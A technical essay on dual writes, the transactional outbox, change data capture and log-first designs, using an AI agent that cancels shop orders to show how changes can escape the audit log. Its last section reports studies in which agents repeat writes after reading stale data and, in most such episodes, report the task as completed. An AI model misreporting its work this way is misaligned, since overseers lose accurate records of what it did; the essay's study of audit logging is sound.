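# Dual writes and the transactional outbox: keeping every agent-caused change in the log

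## How a state change and its log entry come apart

A dual write is a pair of writes to two independent systems that should either both happen or both not happen, but that no single transaction covers. Typically, a program changes a row in its database and then sends a message about the change to other programs. If it stops between the two steps, the database and the messages no longer match. The problem is much older than AI agents. *Using logs to build a solid data infrastructure* (Kleppmann, 2015) described web applications whose code updates a database, then a cache, then a search index, and argued that this popular and easily built arrangement was a bad idea.

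A missing log entry is a bigger problem when an agent caused the change. People rely on the log to find out what an agent did or to undo it, and they won't think to look for an action the log doesn't contain. Any remedy should therefore be judged by how well it ensures that every change an agent causes is logged before it leaves the system.

### One tool call, four changes

Take a shop whose customer-service agent can cancel orders. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, defines as the program around a model that turns its replies into actions. A tool call is the model's request to run a tool. The model itself only writes text; the harness runs the tool and sends back the result. When a customer wants to cancel order 4417, the model requests a tool named cancel_order, whose code does four things in turn:

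1. It changes the order's row in the shop's database from "paid" to "cancelled".
2. It publishes an event, OrderCancelled, for the shop's other programs.
3. It asks the card processor to refund the customer.
4. It emails the customer a confirmation.

PostgreSQL's manual page *Transactions* explains that a database transaction bundles several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. Committing the transaction makes its changes permanent, and rolling it back discards them. An event is a stored record of a particular change. Events go to a broker, a system such as Apache Kafka that stores them and delivers them to subscribers. Here, the warehouse program subscribes to OrderCancelled so that the staff stop packing. Together, the stored events form an event log. Kleppmann describes a log as an append-only, totally ordered sequence of records that is kept durably on disk.

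Some systems go further and derive their current state from the log. In this approach, called event sourcing, an application records every change to its state as an event. *Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) explains it with an example of ships moving between ports. As long as the log is complete, a program can discard the current state and rebuild it by replaying the events from the beginning, or stop partway to see the state on a given day.

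### A crash between two writes

Suppose cancel_order writes to the database first. It marks order 4417 as cancelled, and the database commits the change. Then the process dies before it can publish OrderCancelled, perhaps because the server ran out of memory or someone deployed a new version. The result is a missing event, a change that took effect but has no entry in the log. The warehouse program receives cancellations only through the broker, so the shop ships an order that its own database lists as cancelled. The refund and the email, which come later in the same function, don't happen either.

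Suppose instead that the tool publishes first. The broker stores OrderCancelled and acknowledges it. The tool then tries to update the row, but the database is unreachable or the process crashes before the commit. The log then contains a phantom event, an entry for a change that never took effect. The warehouse puts the goods back on the shelf while the order still reads "paid", and the customer waits for a parcel that nobody will send. A phantom event is hard to withdraw because the log is append-only and, as Janssen points out in *Dual Writes*, other services have probably already seen the event and started work because of it.

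Confluent's *Solving the Dual-Write Problem* illustrates the same two failures with a bank deposit and adds that they can occur without Kafka or microservices. A single program that updates a database and sends an email has the same problem.

It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. The gap between the two writes is short, and Bilgin Ibryam, in an article for Red Hat, calls the probability of a crash inside it small. Developers often tell Janssen that they know about the issue and that nothing has happened so far. That is weak reassurance because these failures raise no error, and Waldron, a Confluent engineer who teaches the subject, warns that their origin is extremely difficult to trace. In *The Dual Write Problem*, Waldron gives the example of a bill payment where the money leaves the account but the payment never goes out. Kleppmann guesses that a team finds out six months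 later, while doing something else.

### Three repairs that fail

Swapping the two writes, the first fix most people think of, replaces missing events with phantom ones, as the two crashes above show. Ibryam lists other problems with it. A subscriber may receive the event before the database has committed, look up order 4417 and find it still "paid". And if the database generates an identifier as part of the change, as it would for a tool that creates orders, the identifier does not yet exist when the event is sent.

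Retrying can handle a brief broker outage, because the event is still in the program's memory and the tool can send it again. But a crash erases that memory. To survive a crash, the tool would have to save the event somewhere durable, and that write can also fail separately from the change to the order, which is the original problem. Some developers publish from a hook that runs after the commit, and have the program store any failed event in the database for a cleanup job to retry. Janssen identifies three problems with this approach: the program may crash before it stores the failed event, the event itself may have caused the failure and will then fail again, and a newer event about the same order may be published before the stored one.

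Ibryam rates retrying a pretty good option overall, provided the service and every downstream consumer can safely repeat the whole operation. The service can then run everything again, including the database commit. But something has to trigger the rerun. On a web page, that is usually a customer pressing the button again. An agent depends on its harness and model instead. The harness may have died in the same crash, and the restarted model may look up order 4417, find it cancelled and reasonably report the job as done, leaving the event still missing.

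The third repair publishes the event inside an open database transaction: begin, update the row, publish, commit. If the process crashes before it publishes, the database rolls back and neither the database nor the log records the cancellation. If the broker refuses the event, the tool can roll back the update. This prevents missing events, as long as the tool waits for the broker's acknowledgement before committing. Phantoms can still occur because the transaction covers only the database. If the process crashes after publishing but before committing, the database undoes the update but the event stays in the log. Janssen notes that the commit can fail even without a crash, on a violated constraint or a concurrent update to the same record. A timeout has the same result if the broker stored the event but its acknowledgement was lost, because the tool then rolls back a change that the log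 already lists.

According to Confluent, the solution is to make one write depend on the other. The program performs only the first write, and a separate process retries the second from durable storage until it succeeds. The most common way to do this is with an outbox, a table where the program records the event in the same transaction as the change.

### What a missing event costs

Suppose the shop also keeps a store-credit balance for each customer, and one customer has 100. The agent grants a credit of 30 as an apology for a late delivery. The database commits the new balance of 130, but the process crashes before publishing the event, so replaying the log gives a balance of 100 instead of 130.

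If the shop ever rebuilds its balances from the log, the customer loses 30, and no program reports an error. Until then, the discrepancy remains after every later event. A purchase of 20 brings the database to 110 and the replay to 80. A purchase of 120 instead would be valid against the database balance of 130, but the replay would fall to minus 20, showing an overdraft that never happened.

Missing and phantom log entries also cause errors when someone uses the log to reverse changes. Fowler observes that an event is easiest to reverse when it records a difference ("add 30") rather than a result ("set the balance to 130"), because the difference can simply be subtracted. Suppose the shop discovers that the agent was granting credits without authority, and an engineer subtracts each credit in the log. The credit missing from the log stays in the customer's balance. If the log also lists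 a phantom credit of 30 for a customer whose balance was 100 all along, reversing it leaves that customer with 70.

Fowler suggests that events which don't record differences should store the previous value, so that a program can restore it. These stored values are also a partial defence against missing log entries, because they can expose gaps. If the replayed balance is 100 but the next event records a purchase that took it from 130 to 110, an increase of 30 is missing from the log. The engineer learns the amount, but not which agent granted it or on whose instruction. If the customer has no later events, there is no stored value to compare with the replay.

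Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, recalls the old bookkeeping rule that one never alters the books. A clerk who finds an error annotates it and adds a compensating entry, so the books remain a complete history of the business, but this method only corrects errors that are in the books.

The same dependence appears in work on auditing AI agents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures the action coverage rate, the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record, separately from how much detail each entry preserves. It also lets a policy check return "undecidable", rather than "comply" or "violate", when the record lacks a field that the rule needs. A missing event can do more harm than an undecidable one because the check may pass when it should fail. For example, a check that every credit had a manager's approval will pass if every logged credit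 has one, even if an unapproved credit was never logged. In their experiments, Nian, Yuan and colleagues recovered some information about responsibility where conventional logs were missing, but they are clear that later investigation cannot recreate evidence that no one captured.

### Two tests for every remedy

Two questions follow from the two kinds of failure, and they apply to every remedy.

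- Does every change have an entry in the log? A missing event is a failure of this test.
- Does every entry correspond to a change that took effect? A phantom event is a failure of this one.

A remedy has to pass both tests, and comparing the total number of entries with the total number of changes won't show whether it does, because the totals still match if one event is missing and another is a phantom. Each entry has to be matched to its own change, which requires an identifier that appears in both.

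A log can pass both tests, with an entry for every change and a change for every entry, and still be wrong because its entries are out of sequence. Kleppmann's first objection to dual writes is that this can happen without a crash. Suppose the agent cancels order 4417 just as an employee reinstates it. The database processes the cancellation first and the reinstatement second, so the order ends up active. The broker receives the two events in the opposite sequence, so every subscriber ends up treating the order as cancelled. Reversing the entries would not affect a total calculated from credits and debits recorded as differences, because addition gives the same sum in any sequence, but it can change an order's final status.

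### Effects outside the database

The shop owns the database, so it can at least roll back the order row, if not the event. But it can't roll back steps three and four of cancel_order once the card processor has paid out the refund or the email has reached the customer. A change like this, outside every store the system can roll back, is called an external effect.

Gray made this distinction in 1981, calling an action protected if the system can and must undo it when the transaction aborts, and real if nobody can undo it once done. His examples of real actions were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. He classed ordinary database and message operations as protected, which suited a system where one transaction manager handled both. The shop's broker is a separate system from its database, which is why publishing an event needs a remedy.

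The caller may not learn whether an external effect happened. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) separates events in the world from what the agent's software observed of them. If the connection drops before a refund tool replies, the outcome of the refund is unknown to the harness. Databases in a shared transaction may also temporarily lack its result, but they run a recovery protocol that eventually determines it. A third-party tool runs no such protocol, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool provides a way to check it, such as a refund status page.

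Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls the gap between a change and its log entry "the interval that cannot be closed". Her example is an agent process that asks a code-hosting service to merge a change, succeeds, and dies before recording the fact. The interval exists even if both systems are perfectly reliable. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for running agents, reproduced this situation in an experiment by killing the agent process after an outside service had committed an operation but before the agent had recorded it. Nobody can tell from the journal alone whether such an operation took effect. Designs that put the log at the centre have the same limit. The agent runtime in *L3M* (2026) stores its records before anything they authorise leaves the process, but *L3M* concedes that an effect on the world and the record of its result remain two operations.

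Replay is useful for rebuilding balances, but it doesn't help here and can do harm. Fowler warned that outside systems cannot distinguish a replay from real processing, so a careless rebuild of the shop's state would refund every cancelled order again. He proposed a gateway that holds back outgoing calls during replays. Agent runtimes commonly record a tool's response and reuse it, but *The Log is the Agent* (2026) acknowledges that this replays only the record of the change the tool made to the outside world when it first ran. Discarding log entries doesn't undo the changes they record either. In *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, Nakajima (2026) considers an agent restarted from an earlier point in its log, with the later entries discarded. If those entries included an email or a charge, the new history omits it even though the customer has already received it.

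The order row and its event can pass both tests if something ties the two writes together. No transaction in the shop's database can make the refund and the email pass, so the remedies for those have to change what the harness records before it acts or when it releases the action.

### Database first, log first, or both

Engineers disagree about even the part of the problem they can solve. KIP-939, an accepted Apache design proposal for Kafka, lists three ways to keep an event log and a database in sync. A program can write to the database and have a tool copy the committed changes into Kafka. It can write to Kafka and update the database from there, which is the idea behind the listen-to-yourself pattern. Or it can write to both.

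According to the proposal, all three approaches have drawbacks. Copying changes out of the database produces events in the odd format of the database's own log. If changes go to Kafka first, a program that has just made a change may not find it when it reads the database, which the proposal calls unacceptable for many or most uses. Writing to both is easy, but any failure is likely to leave them inconsistent. The proposal still prefers writing to both, on the grounds that the other drawbacks are fundamental, while this one can be fixed by making the two writes succeed or fail together. Janssen rejects transactions that span several systems because they require locks, scale badly and need every participant running at the same time. The objection to odd formats applies to raw copies of database changes, and is much weaker when the application composes the event itself and saves it next to the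 row.

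## Writing the change and its event in one database transaction

With a transactional outbox, cancel_order no longer contacts the broker. It changes the row for order 4417 and inserts the OrderCancelled event into the outbox table in one transaction. A separate process, the relay, later reads the outbox and delivers its events to the broker. Janssen, in *Implementing the Outbox Pattern with CDC using Debezium*, compares the table to the outbox in a paper-based office, where finished letters wait for someone to collect them.

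The usual reference for the transactional outbox is *Pattern: Transactional outbox*, from software architect Chris Richardson's online catalogue of patterns for microservices, which are small programs that each have their own database and exchange messages. Richardson requires that the message be sent if the transaction commits and not if it rolls back. He rules out a transaction spanning the database and the message broker, partly because one of the two may not support it. Storing the message in the database needs only an ordinary local transaction. He also wants events to stay in sequence, so if two transactions change the same order, the first one's event must reach the broker first, even when different copies of the service made the changes.

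Gunnar Morling, who formerly led Debezium, an open-source tool that reads changes out of databases, puts more weight on availability. In *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* (2024), an article for the Decodable blog, he argues that a service with an outbox needs only its own database to be running when a request arrives. The shop's agent can cancel an order while Kafka is down, and the event waits in the outbox. The agent can also read the cancelled order back immediately. The warehouse receives the cancellation slightly later, which Morling considers acceptable because the caller has no reason to wait for other programs to receive the event.

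### Origins

The pattern spread as distributed transactions became harder to get. NServiceBus, a messaging library for Microsoft's .NET platform, originally put its queue and the database into one distributed transaction by default, which cloud platforms and queues such as RabbitMQ did not support. *Life without distributed transactions* (Dahan, 2012), a post by the library's creator, described the resulting failures and left the solution for a later post, but readers worked out most of it in the comments. Joseph Daigle proposed saving outgoing messages in the business database, in the same transaction as the business change. Evgeniy Shapiro, crediting Pat Helland's paper *Life beyond Distributed Transactions*, listed six steps in which a program saves the new state together with an intention to send a message, sends the message after the commit, and then deletes the saved intention. When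 another reader asked how to get those six steps, Dahan replied that the Outbox in NServiceBus did exactly this.

Programmers who wanted to start background jobs reached much the same design under a different name. *Transactionally Staged Job Drains in Postgres* (Brandur, 2017) describes writing each job to a staging table in the transaction and having a second process move it to the real queue.

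### The transaction for cancel_order

Debezium's *Outbox Event Router* documents a default outbox table with five columns. The table below adds three more at the end to identify the agent's part in the change.

| Column | Value for this event | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| id | a new random identifier | lets subscribers recognise a repeated event |
| aggregatetype | order | selects the Kafka topic, outbox.event.order |
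| aggregateid | 4417 | serves as the Kafka message key |
| type | OrderCancelled | states what happened |
| payload | old and new status | holds the body of the event |
| agent_id | support-agent-2 | identifies the agent |
| task_id | task-881 | identifies the customer request it was handling |
| tool_call_id | call-5 | identifies the model's request to run the tool |

An aggregate is the object an event is about, here an order. Kafka divides each topic, or named stream, into partitions and keeps events in sequence only within a partition. Events with the same key go to the same partition, so events about order 4417, which share a key, stay in the sequence in which the relay sent them.

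The database part of the tool then looks like this:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE orders
   SET status = 'cancelled'
 WHERE id = 4417 AND status = 'paid';
-- Roll back here unless exactly one row changed.

INSERT INTO outbox
  (id, aggregatetype, aggregateid, type, payload,
   agent_id, task_id, tool_call_id)
VALUES
  (gen_random_uuid(), 'order', '4417', 'OrderCancelled',
   '{"old_status": "paid", "new_status": "cancelled"}',
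   'support-agent-2', 'task-881', 'call-5');

COMMIT;
```

The check after the update is easy to leave out, but SQL does not treat an update that matches no rows as an error. Without the check, if an employee had already cancelled the order, the update would change nothing, the insert would still succeed, and the transaction would commit a phantom event.

The commit relies on the write-ahead log, a file in which PostgreSQL durably records each change before applying it to its tables. The update and the insert have separate entries there, and neither takes effect until PostgreSQL writes a commit entry for their transaction. After a crash, the server reads the log and ignores the changes of any transaction without a commit entry, so either both changes survive or neither does. If the process crashes before the commit, order 4417 still reads "paid" and the outbox has no event. If it crashes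 afterwards, the order is cancelled and the event is in the outbox for the relay to pick up.

The connection may also drop during the commit, before the tool receives the result. To find out whether the commit succeeded, the harness can search the outbox for call-5 once the transaction has ended. If it finds a row, the cancellation took effect.

By default, Debezium sends only the payload as the body of the Kafka message. In its example, the event's id is in a header and the type column doesn't appear. The shop would have to list type, agent_id, task_id and tool_call_id in the table.fields.additional.placement setting, or subscribers would see a cancellation with no agent attached. The payload should also be complete. *The Transactional Outbox Pattern*, a tutorial for Go and PostgreSQL, stores the final body of the event rather than a pointer to the order, because the relay may send it minutes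 later, when the order has changed again.

The transaction covers only tables in the same database. If the harness records tool calls in a separate database, writing to both databases is another dual write. The pattern also works in databases without tables. Richardson suggests storing the outgoing messages as a property of the changed record, so that one write saves both.

### Polling the outbox

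The simplest relay queries the outbox at regular intervals, sends the events it finds, and deletes or marks their rows. AWS's *Transactional outbox pattern* includes a sample that reads the oldest rows, sends them in a batch to SQS, Amazon's queue service, and then deletes them. The sample does not check the response to the batch call. SQS can accept some messages in a batch and reject others, so the code as published could delete an event that SQS had rejected.

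The Go tutorial keeps the rows and fills in a published_at time after sending each one. Every half second, its relay claims up to 100 unsent rows. It commits the claim before contacting the broker, so a slow broker doesn't leave rows locked, and the claim expires after 30 seconds in case the relay has crashed. When the broker rejects an event, the relay retries at growing intervals and gives up after ten attempts, so that one malformed event can't hold up other events indefinitely. The abandoned event stays in the outbox but is missing from the log, so the tutorial calls for alerting a person.

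### A row that the relay never reads

Other relays leave the rows unmarked and remember only the highest row number they have sent. This number, the cursor, makes for a short query, but it can skip events. Suppose the relay has sent everything up to row 40:

1. Transaction A cancels order 4417. Its outbox row takes number 41, and the transaction stays open.
2. Transaction B changes a different order. Its outbox row takes number 42, and B commits.
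3. The relay asks for rows above 40. It can't see row 41 yet, so it sends row 42 and moves its cursor to 42.
4. A commits, and row 41 becomes visible.
5. The relay asks for rows above 42, and never reads row 41.

The shop has cancelled the order and stored the event, yet the warehouse still ships the parcel. The gap at 41 isn't a reliable warning either, because PostgreSQL assigns numbers before the commit and doesn't reuse them after a rollback, so a gap may only mean that a transaction rolled back. AWS's guidance relies on timestamps and sequence numbers to preserve the order of events, but it doesn't account for overlapping transactions that commit in a different order.

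cloudscale.ch's *Generating Truly Sequential IDs in PostgreSQL* (2025) describes the same fault in a real audit log. The hosting company was adding an interface through which customers could poll for actions by their users and API tokens, and it promised that polling would skip no records. Some of its transactions last a few hundred milliseconds because they communicate with outside systems while open. An agent's tool that calls another service in mid-transaction would widen the gap in the same way.

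One repair is to read a row only when no older transaction is still running. PostgreSQL gives each writing transaction an ascending ID and can report the lowest ID still in progress. Dudycz (2022), in *How Postgres sequences issues can impact your messaging guarantees*, stores the transaction's ID in every outbox row and excludes rows that are too recent. With txid for that ID and seq for the row number, the query is:

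```sql
SELECT txid, seq, id, aggregatetype, aggregateid, type, payload
  FROM outbox
 WHERE (txid, seq) > (:last_txid, :last_seq)
   AND txid < pg_snapshot_xmin(pg_current_snapshot())
 ORDER BY txid, seq
 LIMIT 100;
```

Suppose A has ID 900 and B has ID 901. While A is running, the lowest active ID is 900, so the relay reads neither row. After A commits, the relay reads row 41 and then row 42. The cursor has to include the transaction ID, because A might have taken row 42 and B row 41. If A then commits first, a relay that tracks only row numbers moves to row 42 and misses row 41 again. Dudycz thanks a reviewer for spotting this case.

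Events now wait for the slowest transaction, so a tool that held a transaction open while a model composed its reply would delay the entire log. The query also sorts events by when their transactions received IDs, which Dudycz warns can cause problems in edge cases. In the shop, for example, transaction 900 could start by adding a note to a customer's record. Transaction 901 then cancels order 4417 and commits, and afterward 900 reinstates the order and commits. The order ends up active, but the relay sends the reinstatement before the cancellation, so the warehouse stops packing.

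cloudscale.ch numbers its rows in a way that avoids this. A trigger gives each log row a second number at the very end of its transaction, under a lock that only one transaction can hold and that the database releases at commit. The numbers then follow the order of commits, and transactions queue only briefly. Dudycz tried a blunter version, a counter that stays locked from its first use until the transaction ends, and found the slowdown unacceptable for an outbox.

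A relay that marks rows as sent doesn't lose row 41, because it finds the row unmarked on its next pass and sends it after row 42. For two changes to the same order, the database usually prevents this reversal, because the second update has to wait for the first transaction to commit. This works if each tool updates the order before inserting its event and only one relay is sending.

Relays that delete rows need more care. Brandur's relay reads a batch and then deletes every row up to the highest number it read. If transaction A committed between those two statements, the relay would delete row 41 before sending it. Brandur therefore runs both statements in one transaction at the "repeatable read" isolation level, where the deletion can only affect rows visible to the earlier read.

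### Reading the database's own log

Change data capture (CDC) reads the events from the write-ahead log instead of querying the outbox. The relay's cursor is then a position in that log, and PostgreSQL sends the relay a transaction's changes when it reaches that transaction's commit entry. In the example, B's commit entry comes before A's, so the relay receives row 42 and then row 41. A late commit can't end up behind the cursor because the database adds entries only at the end of the log.

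Morling recommends CDC whenever possible because it preserves the exact order of commits and avoids constantly querying the database. Richardson, in *Pattern: Transaction log tailing*, calls it "guaranteed to be accurate" but notes that every database needs its own solution, such as MySQL's binary log or DynamoDB's streams.

CDC can undermine the availability that Morling counts as an advantage of the outbox. A tutorial carried by Postgres Weekly explains that PostgreSQL uses a replication slot to record the last position each reader has acknowledged. The server keeps its log files until the reader has acknowledged them, so a relay that stops for an hour misses nothing. But if the relay or the broker is down for long enough, the files can fill the disk and stop the shop's database too. An administrator can cap the space, but then the server eventually discards files that the relay hasn't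 read.

### Outboxes that keep no rows

With CDC, an event has to pass through the database's log but doesn't have to remain in a table. A tool can insert the event into the outbox and delete it in the same transaction. The log contains both operations, and Debezium passes on the insert and ignores the deletion. Anyone who queries the table finds it empty.

PostgreSQL can also do without the table. Its function pg_logical_emit_message() writes a message straight to the write-ahead log:

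```sql
SELECT pg_logical_emit_message(true, 'outbox', '{ ... }');
```

The second argument is a label by which the relay recognises outbox events, and the third is the event itself. The first argument ties the message to the transaction. If it were false, the relay would receive the message even if the transaction rolled back. The Postgres Weekly tutorial demonstrates this with two transactions, one of which rolls back. A program that reads the changes through a replication slot receives the messages from both, but only the committed transaction's inserts. Using false would therefore allow phantom OrderCancelled events, though that setting could be useful for recording changes that an agent attempted and the database rejected.

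MySQL offers a similar method using BLACKHOLE tables, which accept rows and discard them. MySQL's *Replication and BLACKHOLE Tables* states that inserts always reach the binary log, whatever the log format. According to MySQL's *The BLACKHOLE Storage Engine*, the log includes committed transactions but not those that roll back. Morling notes that one transaction can write to both a BLACKHOLE outbox and an ordinary orders table. The tool has to supply its own event identifiers, since BLACKHOLE tables don't generate ascending numbers.

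Morling recommends the log-only version to anyone on PostgreSQL because the outbox never grows and needs no cleanup. This is good advice if the outbox only delivers messages, but it may not be if the outbox is also meant to be the lasting record of what agents did.

An outbox that keeps its rows also serves as a record, and one search by task_id lists everything a task changed through tools that use the outbox. The Go tutorial keeps published rows for seven days, partly so that a team can check a subscriber's complaint that an event never arrived, and then deletes them in batches of 10,000. An audit record would have to last much longer. The NServiceBus outbox would not work as an audit record, because what it keeps after dispatch doesn't show what the program sent. Particular Software, which develops the library, says each record then takes up less than 50 bytes, mostly for the original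 message's ID, which is enough to detect a repeat.

If the outbox keeps no rows, the broker soon holds the only copy of each event. Kafka deletes events after seven days by default, so the shop would have to extend that period or copy events to an archive before then. It can't recover lost events from its business tables. Morling explains how to refill a lost topic by scanning the tables and emitting an event for each existing record, with markers around each batch so that newer changes take precedence. Such an event would show that order 4417 is cancelled, but not which agent cancelled it or whether an employee had reinstated it in between. A log-only event is also lost if the server discards a log file before the relay reads it, while a relay that uses an outbox table could reread the rows.

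Someone can alter the rows stored in an outbox table. The Postgres Weekly tutorial gives this as a reason to prefer messages in the write-ahead log. A team that keeps the table can reduce the risk by allowing the agent's database account to insert rows into it but not to update or delete them.

### Load, complexity and delay

Every change now requires an extra insert, which enlarges the database and adds work to each transaction. Morling replies that a log-only outbox removes most of the storage, and that every transaction has some overhead anyway, so one more insert probably won't matter in most cases. He has heard this objection mostly as a theoretical concern, but he gives no benchmark and tells teams to measure their own workload. In an early comment, Dahan reported that the new NServiceBus design ran two to three times as fast as distributed transactions. He didn't describe the test,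 and the figure doesn't measure the overhead compared with having no outbox.

For an audit record, storage is likely to be the larger burden. If the shop's agents made ten changes a second and each event used one kilobyte, keeping every row would add about 315 gigabytes a year. A relay that polls every half second runs 172,800 queries a day. The Go tutorial limits the work in each query with an index that covers only unsent rows.

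Morling accepts that the relay may be one more component to operate, update and secure, but answers that many organisations need CDC anyway and that Java programs can run Debezium as a library inside the service. arc42's *Transactional Outbox* adds that CDC ties the relay to the database's replication protocol. Polling avoids that dependency, but a relay that looks simple can lose events without raising an error, as the skipped row shows.

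Morling also argues that the pattern can simplify the service's code, because developers deal only with the database and don't need to know Kafka, especially if a shared component writes the outbox row for them. But Richardson lists as a drawback that a developer might forget to publish the event. If an agent has dozens of tools and one of them lacks the insert, every change made through that tool goes unrecorded. A shared component reduces this risk, and Richardson, in *Pattern: Publish events using database triggers*, describes an alternative in which the database itself inserts the events. A trigger fires whichever tool made the change, but it can't record which agent or task was responsible unless the tool passes that information along.

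With CDC, the delay from PostgreSQL to Kafka is usually tens of milliseconds, according to Morling, who suggests that if a few hundred milliseconds cause trouble, the boundaries between the services are probably wrong. A polling relay adds up to one polling interval, which is half a second in the Go tutorial, unless the database notifies it at commit. These delays hardly matter for a warehouse or for someone investigating last week's cancellations. They matter more for a program that monitors the broker to stop a misbehaving agent, because it receives each change only after the database has committed it.

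### Durable at commit, delivered later

Once the transaction commits, the cancellation and its event are both in the database. The broker may receive the event milliseconds later or, during an outage, hours later. Anyone who needs to know what an agent has just done should therefore check both the broker and any unsent rows kept in the outbox.

The broker may also receive the event twice. If the relay crashes after the broker stores OrderCancelled but before the relay saves its progress, the relay sends the event again when it restarts. This is at-least-once delivery, so subscribers have to use the event's id to discard repeats.

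Delivery depends on someone keeping the relay working. NServiceBus, for example, sends the stored messages as part of handling the incoming message that caused them. If sending keeps failing after the database has committed, the library moves the incoming message to an error queue, and the stored messages stay unsent until someone fixes the fault and retries.

A database failover can cause the opposite mismatch, leaving an event in the log with no matching change in the database. Many databases copy their changes to a standby server with a slight lag. If the main server fails just after the relay has published OrderCancelled, and the standby takes over without having received that transaction, the order returns to "paid" while the event remains in the log. Making the relay wait until the standby has the transaction prevents this but adds some delay.

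The refund and the confirmation email are still outside the transaction. Particular Software states that its guarantee does not cover operations such as sending email or changing files. cancel_order can insert two more rows, RefundRequested and EmailRequested, next to OrderCancelled instead of performing these steps itself. Separate programs then receive those events and contact the card processor and the mail server. A refund request cannot leave the shop until it has been durably recorded, and if the cancellation rolls back, both requests roll back with it. But these rows record only that the agent asked for a refund and an email. The tool should return a pending status for the refund to the model, or the agent may tell the customer that the money is already on its way.

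## Writing the event first and updating the database from it

With an outbox, the broker receives an event only after the database has committed the change. The listen-to-yourself pattern reverses this. The cancel_order tool publishes OrderCancelled and writes nothing to the database. A separate process in the order service, the updater, subscribes to OrderCancelled, as the warehouse program does, and changes the row for order 4417 when the event arrives.

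### The case for putting the log first

The tool makes only one write, so a crash can't leave one write done and another missing. Every cancellation is in the log before it is in the orders table. The order changes only if the tool writes the event, whereas with an outbox a developer can forget to insert the row and the order still changes. The shop can enforce this by giving the agent's tools read-only access to the orders table and letting only the updater write to it.

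Kleppmann proposed this design in 2015 as the alternative to dual writes. The application only appends to a log, and the database, the cache and the search index each read the log in order. Because they all apply the same changes in the same order, a simultaneous cancellation and reinstatement can't leave them permanently inconsistent. A store that has been offline resumes from the last position it processed. Kleppmann credited many of the ideas to a 2013 essay by Jay Kreps, a former colleague at LinkedIn.

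Yet for the time being, Kleppmann preferred writing to one database and extracting the log from it with CDC. When the event is written first, the stores lag behind the log, so a user may not see a change they have just made, and he considered the known fixes too experimental to recommend the design yet.

Four years later, Kleppmann, Beresford and Svingen (2019), in *Online Event Processing*, argued for log-first designs with fewer reservations. Appending a single event is atomic, so either every subscriber eventually receives it or none does. A subscriber that crashes may process some events twice but never skips one. If one subscriber fails, the publisher and the other subscribers continue working. Their case study is the New York Times, which keeps all the text it has published since 1851 in a single Kafka partition. The event for an image always precedes the event for an article that uses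 it, so no subscriber has an article that refers to a missing image. But an agent handling refunds has less room for delay than a newspaper's search index, which can run slightly behind without causing much trouble.

The pattern is called "listen to yourself", which is also the title of a blog post, *Listen to Yourself*, on microservices that communicate through events. In *The Listen to Yourself Pattern*, Waldron illustrates the pattern with a fitness tracker that uploads a day's readings. The service publishes a DeviceSynced event, replies immediately and analyses the data later, so the user's phone doesn't have to stay connected during the analysis.

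### Cancelling order 4417 through the log

The cancellation now takes four steps:

1. The tool publishes OrderCancelled with the key 4417 and the identifiers of the agent, task and tool call.
2. The broker stores the event at position 57 of its partition and acknowledges it. The tool tells the model that the shop has accepted the cancellation.
3. The updater reads event 57. The warehouse program and the program that issues refunds read it too, at about the same time.
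4. The updater changes the order's row and, in the same database transaction, records that it should read position 58 next.

Kafka calls these positions offsets and can store each subscriber's offset itself, but saving it there would make step four another dual write. AxonOps' *Offset Management*, a documentation page for Kafka users, gives sample code that saves the offset in the same transaction as the order and returns to the saved offset on restart. For event 57, the updater's transaction would be:

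```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE orders
   SET status = 'cancelled'
 WHERE id = 4417 AND status = 'paid';

UPDATE updater_position
   SET next_offset = 58
 WHERE topic = 'orders' AND partition_no = 3
   AND next_offset <= 57;
-- Roll back here unless exactly one position row changed.

COMMIT;
```

The condition on next_offset prevents a second copy of the updater, perhaps one left running during a deployment, from applying event 57 again. The table shows the result of a crash at each point.

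| Crash | Event log | Order row | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool stops before the broker stores the event | no entry | paid | The harness can safely run the tool again |
| Tool stops after the broker stores the event, before the acknowledgement arrives | OrderCancelled | paid | The updater cancels the order, but a harness that reruns the tool adds a second event |
| Updater stops before its commit | OrderCancelled | paid | The database discards both updates, and the restarted updater reads event 57 again |
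| Updater stops after its commit | OrderCancelled | cancelled | The restarted updater continues at 58 |

None of these crashes leaves a cancelled order without an event. If the updater had saved its offset in Kafka instead, a crash between the two writes would make it process the event twice. Processing a cancellation twice is harmless, but applying a store credit of 30 twice would raise a balance of 100 to 160.

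The pattern handles phantom events less well. Between steps two and four, the log lists a cancellation that hasn't taken effect, and Kleppmann and colleagues concede that there is no upper bound on how long a subscriber takes to process an event. If the updater is down for six hours, the orders table won't match the log during that time.

### An agent that reads too soon

Suppose the updater is two seconds behind. The agent calls cancel_order, receives "accepted", and then calls get_order. The row still says "paid", so the agent treats the cancellation as failed. It may call cancel_order again, which puts a second OrderCancelled in the log for one cancellation. It may instead call a separate refund tool, and the customer is refunded twice when the refund program processes event 57. Or it may tell the customer that the order can't be cancelled, just before the updater marks it cancelled.

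*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calls this failure delayed visibility. A check against stale data can cause the retry it was meant to prevent, even though checking before retrying is normally good practice.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens, using six simulated services and a hidden record of every action they carried out. In one comparison, a service performed a write but its reply was lost, and the agent read the state back before deciding whether to repeat the write. Agents duplicated the action in 13.4% of episodes when reads lagged and 0.8% when reads were current. Across a wider set of faults, leading models produced fewer duplicates with no way to check than with lagging reads (13% against 31%). When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human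 operator, who in the simulation could see what had happened. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

These rates don't transfer directly to listen-to-yourself, because Li's agents had received a timeout or an error, while the shop's agent has been told "accepted" and may be more willing to wait. But either kind of agent can mistake an old value for evidence of failure. The old value also remains in the conversation. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, points out that a model keeps treating a value it has read as current until something makes it read again or sends it the change. If the customer writes back ten minutes later, the agent may still describe order 4417 as paid.

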